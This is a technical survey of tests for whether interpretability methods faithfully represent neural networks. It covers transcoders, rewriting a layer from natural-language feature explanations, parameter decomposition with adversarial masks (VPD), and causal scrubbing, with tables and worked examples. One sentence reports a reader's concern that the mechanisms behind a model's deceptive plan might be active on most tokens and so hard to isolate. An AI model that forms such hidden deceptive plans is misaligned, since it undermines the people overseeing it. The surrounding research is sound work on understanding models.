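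The loss in accuracy varies greatly with the model and the kind of replacement. In a version of CLIP with smaller patches, full replacement lowered accuracy on ImageNet-100 by only 1.2 points with one rule for choosing active features, and by 13.6 points with another. In the first model, ordinary transcoders did slightly better than cross-layer ones under full replacement, scoring 53.89% on CIFAR-100 and 70.10% on ImageNet-100. Letting features contribute across layers did not make this replacement more accurate, so the argument for it depends on the attribution it allows.

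Accuracy also fails to capture some of the change. In another experiment, Chatzoudis and colleagues replaced only the final layer, then removed the contribution of whichever earlier or current layer mattered most for each image. On COCO, accuracy fell only from 43.26% to 42.98%, but the KL divergence from the target model rose from 0.010 to 0.162. The predicted probabilities had shifted even though the number of correct answers barely changed. The occasional accuracy gains in the table also call for caution, because a stand-in that is more accurate than the target model is not behaving the same way.

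### What the untouched parts can do alone

In the last row of the table, accuracy stayed at the original level with all 12 MLP layers replaced, but the replacement applied to only one token per image, so the row does not show that full replacement works. Every patch still passed through the original MLP layers, and the summary token could collect the results through the original attention layers. Chatzoudis and colleagues suggest that the summary token tolerates replacement because it draws on features from many layers, so an error in any one of them matters less. Accuracy may also have held because the patches supplied most of the information needed for classification. Deleting the MLP outputs for the summary token altogether would help to separate the two explanations. If accuracy still stayed near 61%, the stand-ins could account for little of it.

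Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, include a control of this kind. They wanted to explain what changed when further training turned a mathematical language model, the base model, into one that writes out long chains of reasoning, the target model. Their decomposed model keeps the target model's attention layers, goes back to the base model's MLP layers, and adds a small transcoder T, called an adapter, to each:

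h″ = h′ + MLP_base(h′) + T(h′)

The adapter therefore has to capture only the difference between the old and new MLP layers. They compared top predictions over five million tokens of text that the target model had written:

| Model | Top prediction differs from the target model's |
| --- | --- |
| Base model | 39.2% |
| Target model with the base model's MLP layers, no adapters | 28.5% |
| The same with the sparsest adapters | 13.6% |
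| The same with the densest adapters | 9.2% |
| The same with fully retrained MLP layers | 8.5% |

With the densest adapters, the decomposed model agrees with the target model on 90.8% of tokens. But it would agree on 71.5% with no adapters, since much of the text is easy to predict and the attention layers already come from the target model. The adapters therefore account for only the difference, about 19 percentage points. That is still a substantial gain, close to the 20 points from retraining the MLP layers without requiring them to be readable.

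The same control makes their results on reasoning tests more convincing. With adapters, the hybrid wrote answers about as long as the target model's, from around 4,000 tokens on one test to 13,000 on another, and typically recovered 50–90% of the accuracy that the further training had added. Without them, it showed little sign of reasoning at length, so the untouched parts alone cannot explain these results. Because the experiment leaves the base model's MLP layers unexplained, it supports an account of what the training changed but not of how the whole model reasons.

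### Rewriting a layer in English

The stand-ins described so far are readable only in the sense that someone can look at their features and describe them. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, tested the descriptions themselves by making part of a network depend on them. They used Pythia 160M, a small language model, and worked as follows:

1. They trained a transcoder to replace the MLP in the model's sixth layer. It had 32,768 features, of which at most 32 could be active at once.
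2. A language model looked at passages in which a feature was active and wrote a one-sentence explanation of what they had in common.
3. Llama 3 8B, another language model, read the explanation and a new passage. It rated from 0 to 10 how strongly the feature should be active on the passage's last token, and Paulo and Belrose took the average rating, weighted by the probability it gave to each number.
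4. They rescaled the predictions so that, over many passages, each feature's predicted values had the same distribution as its real ones.
5. They kept the 32 largest predictions, passed them through the transcoder's original decoder and let the rest of the network run.

If the explanations captured what the features respond to, the network should have performed about as well with them as with the transcoder alone. Paulo and Belrose measured the network's loss over 10,000 prompts and compared it with the loss of checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved during training. The transcoder alone raised the loss to that of a checkpoint trained on only 25% of the data. When written explanations drove every feature, the loss matched that of a checkpoint trained on 10–15%. These percentages are approximate because the checkpoints' loss on these prompts did not fall steadily.

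The result was about the same when they deleted the layer by setting its output to zero, so it is little evidence of partial success, even though a checkpoint at 10–15% of training can still produce a good deal of sensible text. A program that ignored every explanation and predicted that no feature was ever active would have done almost as well. They found much the same with a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream.

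Deleting one MLP layer removes only that layer's contribution to the residual stream and keeps everything earlier layers added. This makes it a much stricter baseline than zeroing the stream itself, which Gao and colleagues criticised as too lenient.

The written explanations recover about zero loss when the baseline is deleting the layer, but they could score very well when the baseline is uniform guessing. The network's original loss on these prompts was 3.19, and uniform guessing would give about 10.8. If deleting the layer raised the loss by 0.3 (a hypothetical figure), the network without the layer would still score 96% against the uniform-guessing baseline.

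Paulo and Belrose blame explanations that are too vague. The important quantity is specificity, the share of inactive cases that the predictor correctly labels inactive. With 32,768 features, even 99% specificity would produce more than 300 false positives on every token, ten times the number of features that should be active. The measured average was around 80%, which implies about 6,500 false positives per token. The rescaling in step 4 removes most of them but also turns off many features that should be active. Without rescaling, the network performed as if it had barely been trained, and rewriting even a fifth of the features seriously harmed performance.

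False alarms can cause a replacement to raise the loss more than deletion does. This happened when Paulo and Belrose chose features to rewrite at random instead of starting with those that had the best explanations. Li and Janson call this kind of damage spoofing.

The failure has other possible causes. The predictions came from a fairly small language model, which may have misapplied some good explanations. The rescaling also depended on a limited sample, and when the researchers used the true distribution of activations on the test prompts instead, the rewritten model did better than deletion. They expected a larger sample to help in the same way but found this impractical, as the experiment already took 327 million separate predictions. The explanations may therefore contain more information than the main result suggests. Still, the experiment shows that an explanation can sound right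 to a reader but be far too imprecise to run the network with.

There was also a part of the transcoder that no explanation covered. Paulo and Belrose had added a direct linear path from its input to its output, because this improved the fit:

T(x) = W₂ TopK(W₁x + b₁) + W_skip x + b₂

The written explanations describe the features in the first term and leave out W_skip x. If the rewritten model had performed well, someone would have needed to check how much of its performance came from the skip term.

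### Whether the stand-in computes in the same way

A control for the untouched parts can show that a replacement does useful work, but the replacement may do that work differently from the layers it replaced. For example, several replacements may work only in combination. If researchers train them together to match the final output, an early replacement can make an error that a later one learns to correct. The final output can then look right even though no single replacement matches its original layer.

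Mixed runs can reveal whether the replaced layers depend on each other's corrections. Hu and colleagues run the first few layers of one model, pass the activations to the remaining layers of the other, and measure how far the output moves from the target model's. If the replaced layers do depend on each other's corrections, the mixed run should go wrong, because the original layers will not supply them. The training procedure includes a penalty for such failures, called a bridging loss, which covers runs that switch once from one model to the other. With 28 layers, each either original or replaced, there are about 268 million possible combinations, so the penalty covers only a tiny fraction of them.

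With the bridging loss, every mixed run they report stayed closer to the target model than full replacement did, and runs with more original layers stayed closer. They take this as a sign that each replaced layer approximates its own original. When they trained adapters without the bridging loss, the activations still had a low squared error, but the mixed runs diverged much more, so low reconstruction error was not enough to ensure that old and new layers could work together. A likely reason is that squared error weights deviations in all directions equally, while later layers react strongly to some directions and hardly at all to others.

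A transcoder can match a network's outputs without matching its mechanisms. Šekrst and Geld apply this general point about models to cross-layer transcoders, and credit the argument to an earlier 2026 paper by Šekrst. If researchers judged a transcoder by its outputs alone, they would count it as faithful even if its readable parts corresponded to nothing in the original network.

The best available reply to Šekrst's objection is Olah's point that matching every layer leaves little room for a different algorithm. Olah published it a year before the objection, so it was not a response to Šekrst, but it weakens the objection when applied to final outputs.

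But the objection also applies to a single layer. Suppose a layer receives two numbers, a and b, which are always equal and positive in the training data. The original layer outputs a, and the transcoder outputs b. The reconstruction error is zero on every example, and only an input where a and b differ would reveal the mismatch. Olah gives another example, in which a transcoder memorises a data point that the original treats like any other. Cross-layer transcoders have even more freedom, because a feature from the first layer can contribute directly to the output of the tenth, skipping steps that the target model performs in between.

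Olah suggests also comparing how the layer and its stand-in respond to small changes in the input. The Jacobian, J, is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. His extra penalty is the squared difference between the two tables:

‖J_MLP − J_T‖²

In the example with a and b, the original responds only to a, so its table is (1, 0), while the transcoder's is (0, 1). The penalty is (1 − 0)² + (0 − 1)² = 2 even though the reconstruction error is zero, so training would push the transcoder towards using a. Olah presents this as a preliminary idea. A stand-in might learn to manipulate its Jacobian. He also doubts that a perfect match is desirable, because networks seem to store many features in overlapping sets of neurons, which adds effects to the table that a good explanation should leave out.

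Researchers can also test a stand-in by using it to predict the effect of changing the original model. Šekrst and Geld discuss an experiment in which a model was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The stand-in's attribution graph suggested that the model first identifies Texas and then answers "Austin". When researchers suppressed the Texas feature in the original model and substituted one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". Because this result came from the original model, a badly mistaken stand-in would probably have predicted an effect that failed to appear.

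Other studies differ in how much of the original they keep for this step. Mazur and colleagues replaced only the layers whose features they were changing, and judged the effect on the finished image. The generator also had dozens of later blocks that their graphs did not model. People who did not know which images had been altered labelled the results of ten such experiments. In one, the researchers tried to overcome the generator's preference for a particular colour. Changing features chosen from the graph worked more often than changing the target feature alone, and ruined the object less often than changing features chosen because they tended to be active together. This suggests that the graph contained information about the generator that simple correlations did not. Mao and colleagues describe their interventions as changes to the replacement model with attention frozen, so their results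 depend more on the replacement being accurate.

Hu and colleagues traced the target model's tendency to write words such as "wait" to about 5,600 features, or 2.4% of the total. Removing these features from the adapters shortened the decomposed model's answers by more than half without reducing accuracy on three of four tests. Suppressing the same features in the target model also shortened its answers but slightly reduced accuracy.

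A successful intervention is better evidence than matching outputs. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), reserves its strongest claims about a feature for cases where researchers have changed the feature and measured the effect on behaviour. It also notes that autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting values score almost as well as fully trained ones on several common evaluations, so a good score without an intervention is weak support. Yet Šekrst and Geld point out that even in the Dallas experiment, the features that researchers changed belonged to the transcoder. The answer "Sacramento" shows that the original model responds to that direction as the account predicts, but not that the model represents "Texas" as a single unit, since the direction could combine several things that the model computes separately.

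## Tests that split the weights and switch parts off

A transcoder's features belong to the transcoder rather than to the layer it replaces, so even a successful test leaves some doubt about that layer. Parameter decomposition instead splits the target model's own weights into pieces that add up to the originals. Researchers then switch most of the pieces off on each input and check whether the output stays the same. If it does, the pieces left on are candidates for the mechanisms the network uses on that input.

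### Weight matrices as sums of simple pieces

A weight matrix W converts one list of numbers into another. The simplest nonzero matrices have rank one, meaning each is a column u multiplied by a row vᵀ. Given an activation x, a rank-one matrix computes the number v·x, which is large when x points strongly in the direction v, and outputs u multiplied by that number. It therefore reads from one direction, v, and writes to one direction, u. For example, if v = (1, 1) and u = (2, 0), the activation (3, 1) gives v·x = 4 and an output of (8, 0).

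A decomposition expresses the whole matrix as

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_C v_Cᵀ + Δ

where the remainder Δ is whatever the pieces fail to cover. C can exceed the number of rows or columns in W, which allows for networks that pack more mechanisms into a layer than it has dimensions. But infinitely many sets of pieces have the same sum, so researchers need some further way to choose between them. They use ablation. On any one input, only a few pieces should be necessary, and switching off the others should make no difference.

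### From attribution to adversarial masks

Braun and colleagues introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), in 2025. According to *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025), every APD component was as large as the whole network, so 1,000 components took 1,000 times the memory. For each input, APD estimated the components' importance from gradients, which measure how fast the output changes when a component changes slightly. It then kept the k most important components and trained their sum to reproduce the original network's output. Gradients often poorly predict the effect of removing a component entirely. Researchers also had to choose k in advance, although nobody knows how many mechanisms a real network uses on a given input. Even in toy models, APD found the known mechanisms only within a narrow range of settings.

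Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) replaced the full-sized components with rank-one pieces, each confined to one matrix, and replaced the gradients with a learned prediction. A tiny network attached to each piece takes the value v·x and predicts the piece's causal importance, a number g between 0 and 1. A value of 1 means that removing the piece would change the output, and 0 means that removing all or part of it would have no effect.

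These separate predictors are a problem in text because a predictor that receives the same value at two positions must give both the same importance. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, which extends SPD to small transformers, gives the example "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager", where the second "bank" probably matters more than the first when the network processes "manager". The paper therefore makes importance depend on position. It also describes ablations as "not truly causal", because the effect of removing one piece depends on its interactions with the rest of the model.

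The newest version is adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), which Bushnaq and colleagues, most of them at the interpretability company Goodfire or the research programme MATS, published in April 2026. VPD uses a single large transformer to predict the importance of every piece at every position. It also tests the predictions more harshly, with masks optimised to do as much damage as possible.

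### What the masks and losses enforce

SPD and VPD set the mask on each piece with the formula

m = g + (1 − g) × r

where r is a number between 0 and 1. The mask can therefore take any value in the range [g, 1]. A piece with an importance of 1 always stays fully on, a piece with an importance of 0.4 keeps at least 40% of its strength, and a piece with an importance of 0 can be anywhere between off and on. The remainder Δ always has an importance of 0. SPD draws r at random, while VPD uses both random values and values from the optimiser.

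The reconstruction loss is the KL divergence between the target model's output and the output with the masked weights, averaged over inputs. It penalises predicting that a piece is unneeded when the output depends on it. Alone, however, it has a trivial solution in which every importance is 1, so nothing is switched off and the output always matches.

The minimality loss removes that option by charging for importance:

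minimality loss = sum of |g|^p over all pieces, averaged over positions

Labeling everything unneeded also trivially minimizes this loss. Together, the two losses keep a piece's importance high only when the harm from removing it would exceed the penalty for keeping it. Researchers set the size of the penalty, so they partly choose which pieces count as needed. Bushnaq and colleagues report that too large a penalty ruins the reconstruction and too small a penalty leaves too many pieces on at once. They also lower p from 2 to 0.4 during training, which brings the penalty closer to a count of the pieces in use.

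VPD adds two more penalties. One keeps Δ small. The other is larger for one piece that the network needs on half of all positions than for two pieces that it needs on a quarter each. Without the second penalty, a single rank-one piece could do two unrelated jobs, since the minimality loss does not favor separating them. The researchers saw signs of this in some decompositions, where a piece did one job when v·x was strongly positive and another when it was strongly negative.

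### Why every combination has to work

A simpler test would switch off all the unneeded pieces together and stop there. VPD requires that every set of pieces should reproduce the output as long as it includes the needed ones. The difference shows up when two pieces cancel. Suppose that piece A adds 3 to the network's score for the word "her", piece B subtracts 3, and everything else contributes 2:

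| Mask on A | Mask on B | Score for "her" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 |

Removing both pieces leaves the score at 2, so the simpler test would label both unneeded. But the target model runs both, and an engineer who trusted the label and deleted only A would see the score drop to −1. Under VPD's rule, both importances must be 1. Labelling only B as unneeded also fails, because B's mask could then take any value from 0 to 1, and the score would range from 5 to 2.

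Bushnaq and colleagues give a more extreme case. For every training example, someone could invent a piece that reproduces the target model's output on that example, and label it needed there and unneeded everywhere else. An extra piece, labeled unneeded on every example, would make all the pieces sum to the original weights. With the unneeded pieces off, this decomposition matches the target's output on every training example, but it is just a lookup table that someone could build without examining the target's internals. It fails under VPD's rule, because turning on some of the pieces invented for other examples ruins the output.

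The rule also lets researchers combine explanations. If one set of pieces accounts for the network's answer on one sentence and a different set accounts for its answer on another, the two sets together should account for both, because adding the extra pieces should not change either answer. Without this property, a researcher could collect thousands of explanations for single sentences and still be unable to combine them into an explanation of the network.

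Nobody can check every combination, and random sampling tends to miss the worst ones. In the example above, independent random masks on A and B give an average squared error of 1.5, while the worst masks give 9. The gap is much larger with many pieces. If 50 unneeded pieces each add 0.1 to a score and 50 each subtract 0.1, random masks typically shift the score by about 0.3, but masks that keep only the additions shift it by 5. VPD's optimiser searches for such masks by repeatedly adjusting each r in the direction that increases the error.

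### A small language model in 38,912 pieces

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed 28 million of the 67 million parameters in their four-layer model, leaving out the embeddings, which convert tokens into activations and activations back into predictions. They split 24 matrices into 38,912 pieces, of which 9,972 had an average importance above one millionth by the end of training. At each position, an average of 205 pieces had an importance above 0, about 2% of the 9,972.

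The number of pieces in use seems to reflect something about the network. The researchers repeated the decomposition with half, twice and four times as many pieces available, and each time the network used 6,500 to 7,000 of them (on a slightly different count, which included only pieces active at least once per million tokens). By contrast, the number of active transcoder features grew almost in proportion to the size of the dictionary. A decomposition drifting towards a lookup table should have used the extra pieces.

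The performance results were more mixed. With every piece fully on, the loss barely rose (to 2.72, recovering 82.4% of pretraining compute), so the unexplained remainder contributes little to performance. The loss rose more under random masks (to 2.84, recovering 26.9%). It was higher still under rounded masks, which keep each piece above a threshold fully on and switch off the rest. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 increased the compute recovered only from 8.0% to 11.3%, and a threshold of 0 recovered 11.8%, with a loss of 2.94.

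If the unneeded pieces made no difference, the loss would have stayed at 2.72 under random masks and under the threshold of 0. That threshold removes only the pieces that the importance network valued at exactly 0, so the whole increase from 2.72 to 2.94 comes from removing them. Each may matter very little, but together they account for much of what the network learned late in training. The random masks raise the loss less, partly because they leave an unneeded piece at half strength on average.

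### When an optimiser chooses the masks

The optimiser's masks did far more damage. For this test, it had to apply the same choices to all 128 sequences in a batch, and the researchers varied how many steps it could take to improve them:

| Optimisation steps | KL divergence from the target model |
| --- | --- |
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

At 20 steps, the decomposed model typically gives the target model's favoured tokens a bit less than half the probability that the target does, and its text still makes some sense. By 160 steps, it is much worse than a program that gives every token the same probability, whose divergence could not exceed 10.83. The masked network now gives high probability to the wrong tokens, even though the optimiser could only weaken pieces that the importance network had labelled at least partly unneeded.

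Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness would be the wrong goal. When a network packs many mechanisms into the same neurons, the idle ones have small effects on the output that normally cancel out. An optimiser can remove only the effects that push one way, so the rest no longer cancel, as in the example with 100 small pieces. To pass such a test, an explanation would have to label almost everything as needed, which would rule out short explanations that the researchers consider valid. They concede that the idle mechanisms slightly affect the output, so an account that leaves them out is "*mostly* mechanistically faithful".

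They instead propose treating a decomposition as robust enough if the ablations people would actually perform are unlikely to be among the harmful ones. For example, someone who wants to erase a model's knowledge of biology would switch off the pieces that matter for biology, and doing so is very unlikely to harm the model's output on a sentence about cooking.

This is a reasonable defence of some failure, but it doesn't fully explain the table. The researchers made the optimiser share masks across sequences so that it could not exploit quirks of individual inputs, and it still caused a collapse on all 128 at once. They say the decomposition is less robust than they would like and expect that it can be improved substantially. Applying the masks from one batch to new text would help show what went wrong, because masks that exploit a flaw in the decomposition should do damage there too, while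 masks that act as finely tuned noise should not.

Some of the damage may also arise because the test is too strict about what counts as a part. A mechanism may consist of several rank-one pieces that always work together, and nobody would propose removing only half of them. VPD groups pieces into larger components only after training, so its optimiser can split a mechanism that the finished account would treat as one component. The researchers don't know how much this matters in practice.

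Adversarial training seems to help. In an otherwise identical run without it, the decomposed model performed worse, especially when the masks on unneeded pieces were close to their minimum.

### A pronoun from six pieces

The strongest evidence for testing many combinations comes from tests on single sentences. Given "The princess lost", the target model assigns a probability of 0.586 to "her" as the next word. Bushnaq and colleagues searched a fixed set of pieces for the fewest that would keep this probability high. Six were enough when the only test was to switch off all the unneeded pieces together. When the probability also had to stay high under random masks and the optimiser's masks, the search kept 150.

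| Pieces kept | Others off | Others at random | Others set by the optimiser |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The six pieces are easy to interpret: four carry the information that "princess" is female to the next position, and two detect the verb "lost" and favour a pronoun. They also work on "The lady lost". But they give "her" a much higher probability than the target model does, because they omit the pieces that promote other words. The search rewarded a high probability for "her" rather than a match with the target, so the 150 pieces also make "her" too probable. Testing with random masks would not have revealed the problem either, since a search that used them found 14 pieces that also failed against the optimiser.

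Another sentence shows that a graph can reproduce the target model's answer but wrongly predict the effect of removing a part. The target model correctly closes the bracket in "< u , v >", with a probability of 0.547. The researchers removed the pieces that write the output of one attention layer at the position of "v". The probability fell to 0.015 in the target model but stayed at about 1.000 in the decomposed model with all unneeded pieces off, which would suggest that the layer was irrelevant. With the optimiser's masks instead, the decomposed model's probability fell to 0.021, close to the target's 0.015.

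Bushnaq and colleagues say in a post announcing the method that such results cast some doubt on most other methods for finding subnetworks, which use random replacements or remove as much as they can. The reasoning applies widely, but the evidence so far comes from a few short prompts in one small model.

Individual pieces also have some predictable effects in the target model itself. Removing the piece with the most influence on "her" changes the top prediction to "his". In another test, the researchers rewrote the output direction of a piece that responds to the start of emoticons, so that the model would complete them as surprised faces. The edit worked, with some side effects on other text. A conventional fine-tuning method with 947 examples made the same change with fewer side effects, and the researchers say they picked a favourable case. The edit is still evidence that the piece does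 in the target model roughly what its label suggests.

### A fair comparison with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues also compared VPD with transcoders by replacing all four MLP layers of the same model. With each method's usual training, VPD increased the loss less than transcoders did for any given number of active parts, under three ways of counting them. But VPD trains on the model's final output, while transcoders normally train to match each layer. When the researchers trained transcoders on the final output too, VPD's advantage disappeared.

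The retrained transcoders also had a weakness. The researchers trained some of them on clean inputs, which are the original model's activations, and others on inputs that already contained errors from earlier transcoders. The table gives the increase in loss when the transcoders were tested on the type of input they were trained on and when they were tested on the other type.

| Method | Tested on clean inputs | Tested with accumulated errors |
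| --- | --- | --- |
| Transcoders trained on clean inputs | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Transcoders trained with accumulated errors | 1.6 to 2.2 | 0.32 at best |
| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

A replacement that computed the same function as its layer would do about equally well in both conditions. The transcoders must have learned to compensate for a particular pattern of errors. Bushnaq and colleagues think VPD's best score is slightly worse because VPD does not compensate in this way.

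The comparison still favours VPD in one respect, because VPD masks a random selection of matrices on every training step. Its training therefore includes conditions similar to both tests, while each transcoder trained under only one. Hu and colleagues' bridging loss, which trains transcoders on runs that mix original and replaced layers, suggests that more varied training might make transcoders steadier too. The table can't show how much of VPD's stability comes from using the original weights until both methods train under equally varied conditions.

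### What the importance network might contribute

Using the original weights does rule out one rival explanation, that the decomposition solves the problem with units the target model doesn't have. A transcoder can do this, but VPD keeps the target's attention mechanism and nonlinear functions, and the original architecture could have contained any of the masked matrices.

However, the decomposed model also includes the importance network, whose published dimensions imply about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the target model has. The importance network receives the activations from all four layers at every position in the text, including later ones. Later words can help its predictions, since whether the target model needs to store something about "bank" may depend on whether "manager" follows. These predictions also change from word to word, so the masked network applies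 different weights at different positions, which the target model never does.

A network of this size could do some of the model's computation itself. For example, if one piece of a decomposition always promotes "his" and another always promotes "her", the importance network could work out the right pronoun, keep the matching piece and remove the other. The output would be correct, but the pieces would have played no part in choosing the pronoun.

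VPD's rule about combinations is a good defence against this. In the pronoun example, the output would change as soon as the piece for the wrong pronoun was on. If the rule held perfectly, the importance network could not influence the output, because the result would be the same with every piece on and no selection. But the rule holds only approximately. Bushnaq and colleagues warn that training on the scores with importances as masks, or with rounded masks, would make it trivial to get nearly perfect results on them. They left these scores out of the training, which makes VPD's 8% to 12% of compute under rounded masks more credible than a much higher figure from a method that trains on its own masks. A direct test would fix one set of pieces for a whole class of sentences, such as those that need a pronoun, and run the network without any selection.

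### Which pieces the losses can tell apart

Even perfect robustness on the training data would leave some freedom in the choice of pieces. Take the earlier example of a layer that outputs a when it receives two numbers, a and b, that are always equal in training. Its weights are (1, 0), and one possible decomposition is

(1, 0) = (0, 1) + (1, −1)

The piece (0, 1) outputs b, and the piece (1, −1) outputs a − b, which is always zero in training. Switching the second piece partly or fully off therefore has no effect in training, and VPD's losses would score this decomposition as highly as the correct one. Yet the only needed piece uses b, while the target model uses a. The two pieces still add up to the original weights, but a researcher would ignore the second piece as unused, even though it corrects the mistake.

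The method also relies on the network using different mechanisms at different times. A reader of the announcement worried that the most important ones, such as those behind a deceptive plan, might be active on a large share of tokens. Someone replied under Bushnaq and colleagues' post that VPD can find pieces that are active this often. Two of the pieces it found, which together direct attention to the previous token, are needed on 96.7% and 99.8% of positions. But the person replying conceded that the method would struggle to separate many circuits in the same layer if the network used all of them at every position.

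Repeated runs give a rough idea of how much a decomposition can vary. Bushnaq and colleagues ran VPD from different random starting points and matched each piece with its closest counterpart in another run. On a scale where 1 means identical directions, the average similarity was 0.52 for the directions that pieces read and 0.48 for those they write, compared with 0.13 for both before training. For whole pieces, it was 0.28. Transcoders trained layer by layer reached 0.81, but those trained on the final output, as VPD is, reached 0.44. The researchers are unsure how much importance to give these figures, because a network may have many equally faithful decompositions. If so, preserved performance can support one decomposition without showing that it is the only correct one.

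## Tests that swap activations between inputs

Switching off part of a network shows whether that part matters, but shows little about what information it carries. To test claims about that information, researchers swap activations between inputs. Suppose someone claims that a part records only whether a number is odd. Replacing its activation for 3 with its activation for 7 should then have no effect, while replacing it with its activation for 4 should change the output as an even number would. Causal scrubbing checks whether swaps like the first leave the output unchanged, and interchange interventions check whether swaps like the second change it as predicted.

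### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) introduced the first method, a single procedure intended to test almost any hypothesis about a network's mechanism. A researcher names certain parts of the network and states which feature of the input each part represents and which earlier parts it depends on. Everything else counts as irrelevant. The procedure then makes every activation swap that the hypothesis permits, all at once, and measures the loss.

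A small example, adapted from Redwood's, has a network that receives three numbers and should answer "yes" if either of the first two is greater than 3. The hypothesis is that part A records whether the first number is greater than 3, part B does the same for the second, and part D combines them into an answer. Part C also feeds into D but is supposed to be irrelevant. For the input (5, 6, 7), where the correct answer is "yes", one round might go as follows:

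1. D should record "yes", so draw another input with that answer, such as (8, 0, 4).
2. On (8, 0, 4), A should record "yes", so draw another input whose first number is greater than 3, such as (6, 1, 2). A should ignore the other two numbers, so take those from a random input, such as (1, 7, 5). A then runs on (6, 7, 5).
3. On (8, 0, 4), B should record "no", so draw an input whose second number is at most 3, such as (9, 3, 9). Take the other two numbers from a random input, such as (4, 8, 0). B then runs on (4, 3, 0).
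4. Run C on a random input, such as (0, 2, 1).
5. Let D combine the three activations, and compare its answer with the correct answer for (5, 6, 7).

None of the three activations comes from the original input, but D should still output "yes" if the hypothesis is right. Researchers repeat this for many inputs and average the loss.

A wrong hypothesis usually lowers accuracy. Suppose the inputs are random digits from 0 to 9 and the researcher had also called B irrelevant. B's activation would then come from a random input and have the wrong value 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). A wrong value changes the answer only when the first number is 3 or less (40% of inputs), so accuracy would fall from 100% to about 81%.

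### The bracket and induction studies

Redwood applied the method to the small bracket classifier described earlier. All the hypotheses below name the same three attention heads as the ones that matter, but they differ in how much they specify about where those heads get their information.

| What the hypothesis specifies | Loss recovered |
| --- | --- |
| How the two heads that compare the numbers of open and closed brackets get their information | 88% |
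| How the head that checks the nesting gets its information | 84% |
| Both | 72% |

The score falls as the hypothesis becomes more specific, because a more specific hypothesis permits more swaps. Testing the last hypothesis mixes activations from up to 51 inputs into a single prediction, 42 of them for the nesting head alone. Redwood concluded that the account was reasonably but not completely accurate, which is generous because a constant guess would score 87% on this scale.

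The second study concerned induction in a two-layer language model with no MLP layers. Induction means predicting that B will follow A because "A B" appeared earlier in the text. In the standard account, a head in the first layer records at each position which token came before it, and an induction head in the second layer attends to a position whose previous token matches the current one. On web text chosen so that induction would often help, this account recovered only 35% of the loss.

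The researchers then let the induction head match three consecutive tokens instead of one and use more of the first layer's output. They also handled separately three first-layer heads that attend to earlier copies of the current token. The revised hypothesis recovered 86%. Part of the gain may simply reflect a weaker claim, because each revision let more information through. Still, the 35% is good evidence that the standard account left out much of what this model does.

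One of the researchers has since called negative results like these the project's core contribution, and wrote that they led the team to abandon interpretability work a few months later. In the same comment, the researcher suggested that few others had adopted the method because it was somewhat annoying to implement and made people's explanations look bad. Another commenter replied that it had worked decently on very small models, including networks trained to do modular arithmetic, where the published explanation held up quite well.

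### Hypotheses that permit the same swaps

Causal scrubbing uses a hypothesis only to decide which inputs are interchangeable at each part of the network, so it cannot distinguish two hypotheses that permit the same swaps. If the sentences about doctors in the dataset are also the sentences about hospitals, a part that detects doctors will pass as a hospital detector. The method also requires swapped inputs to match exactly on the hypothesized feature, which makes it hard to test a feature that varies continuously or that only one input in the dataset has.

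A similar problem arises when two procedures always give the same output. Suppose a program receives two digits, x and y, from 1 to 9 and checks whether 1/x is less than 1/y. The hypothesis that it checks whether x is greater than y passes perfectly, although the program never compares x and y directly. In an appendix, *Causal scrubbing* allows replacing a function with any other that gives the same output on every input, even a lookup table, and says that the method is not meant to guarantee that an interpretation is mechanistic.

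The parity account from the first section, in which the network works out whether each digit is odd, passes for the same reason. Under this account, the activation carrying the first digit matters only through whether that digit is odd. Swapping 3 for 5 doesn't change whether the sum is odd, so the loss stays the same. The account correctly describes what the answer depends on, but the network still computes the answer by adding the digits.

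One of the method's developers replied that splitting a hypothesis into more parts makes its predictions more distinctive. For example, a hypothesis that assigns each step of quicksort to a part of the network should fail the test if the network uses merge sort, even though both algorithms sort correctly.

The reply is correct in a simple case. Suppose a program adds a and b, then adds c, but the hypothesis is that it adds b and c first. On (1, 2, 3), b + c is 5, so the hypothesis allows the first step's value to be replaced with its value on (9, 4, 1), where b + c is also 5. The program's first step actually gives 13 on that input, so the final answer becomes 13 + 3 = 16 instead of 6. An experiment with four digits tested all 24 orders of addition as hypotheses. The loss stayed at zero when only the first two digits were switched, which doesn't change any intermediate sum, and it generally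 rose as the proposed order moved further from the real one.

Splitting the parity account into smaller steps also exposes it. Its final step, "answer 'odd' if the two bits differ", could include an intermediate value for "the first is odd and the second is even". After the addition, the network holds only the sum, which doesn't reveal which number was odd, so no activation can represent that value. However, even the smallest steps in a hypothesis don't specify how the network carries them out. The developer later regretted presenting causal scrubbing as a test of hypotheses, and would have preferred to say that it derives a strong prediction from a hypothesis, so that a failure counts against the hypothesis but a success doesn't establish it.

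### Errors that cancel between inputs

A hypothesis can also pass causal scrubbing when it is wrong about the input-output behaviour. The test compares average losses, so swaps that lower the loss on some inputs can offset swaps that raise it on others.

Suppose a network receives two bits and should output 1 if they differ, but in fact always outputs the first bit. A researcher claims that it outputs the second. Causal scrubbing therefore preserves the second bit and draws the first at random:

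| Input | Correct output | Network's output | Network's error | Average error after swaps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The average error is 0.5 in both cases, so the test registers no damage from a hypothesis that names the wrong bit.

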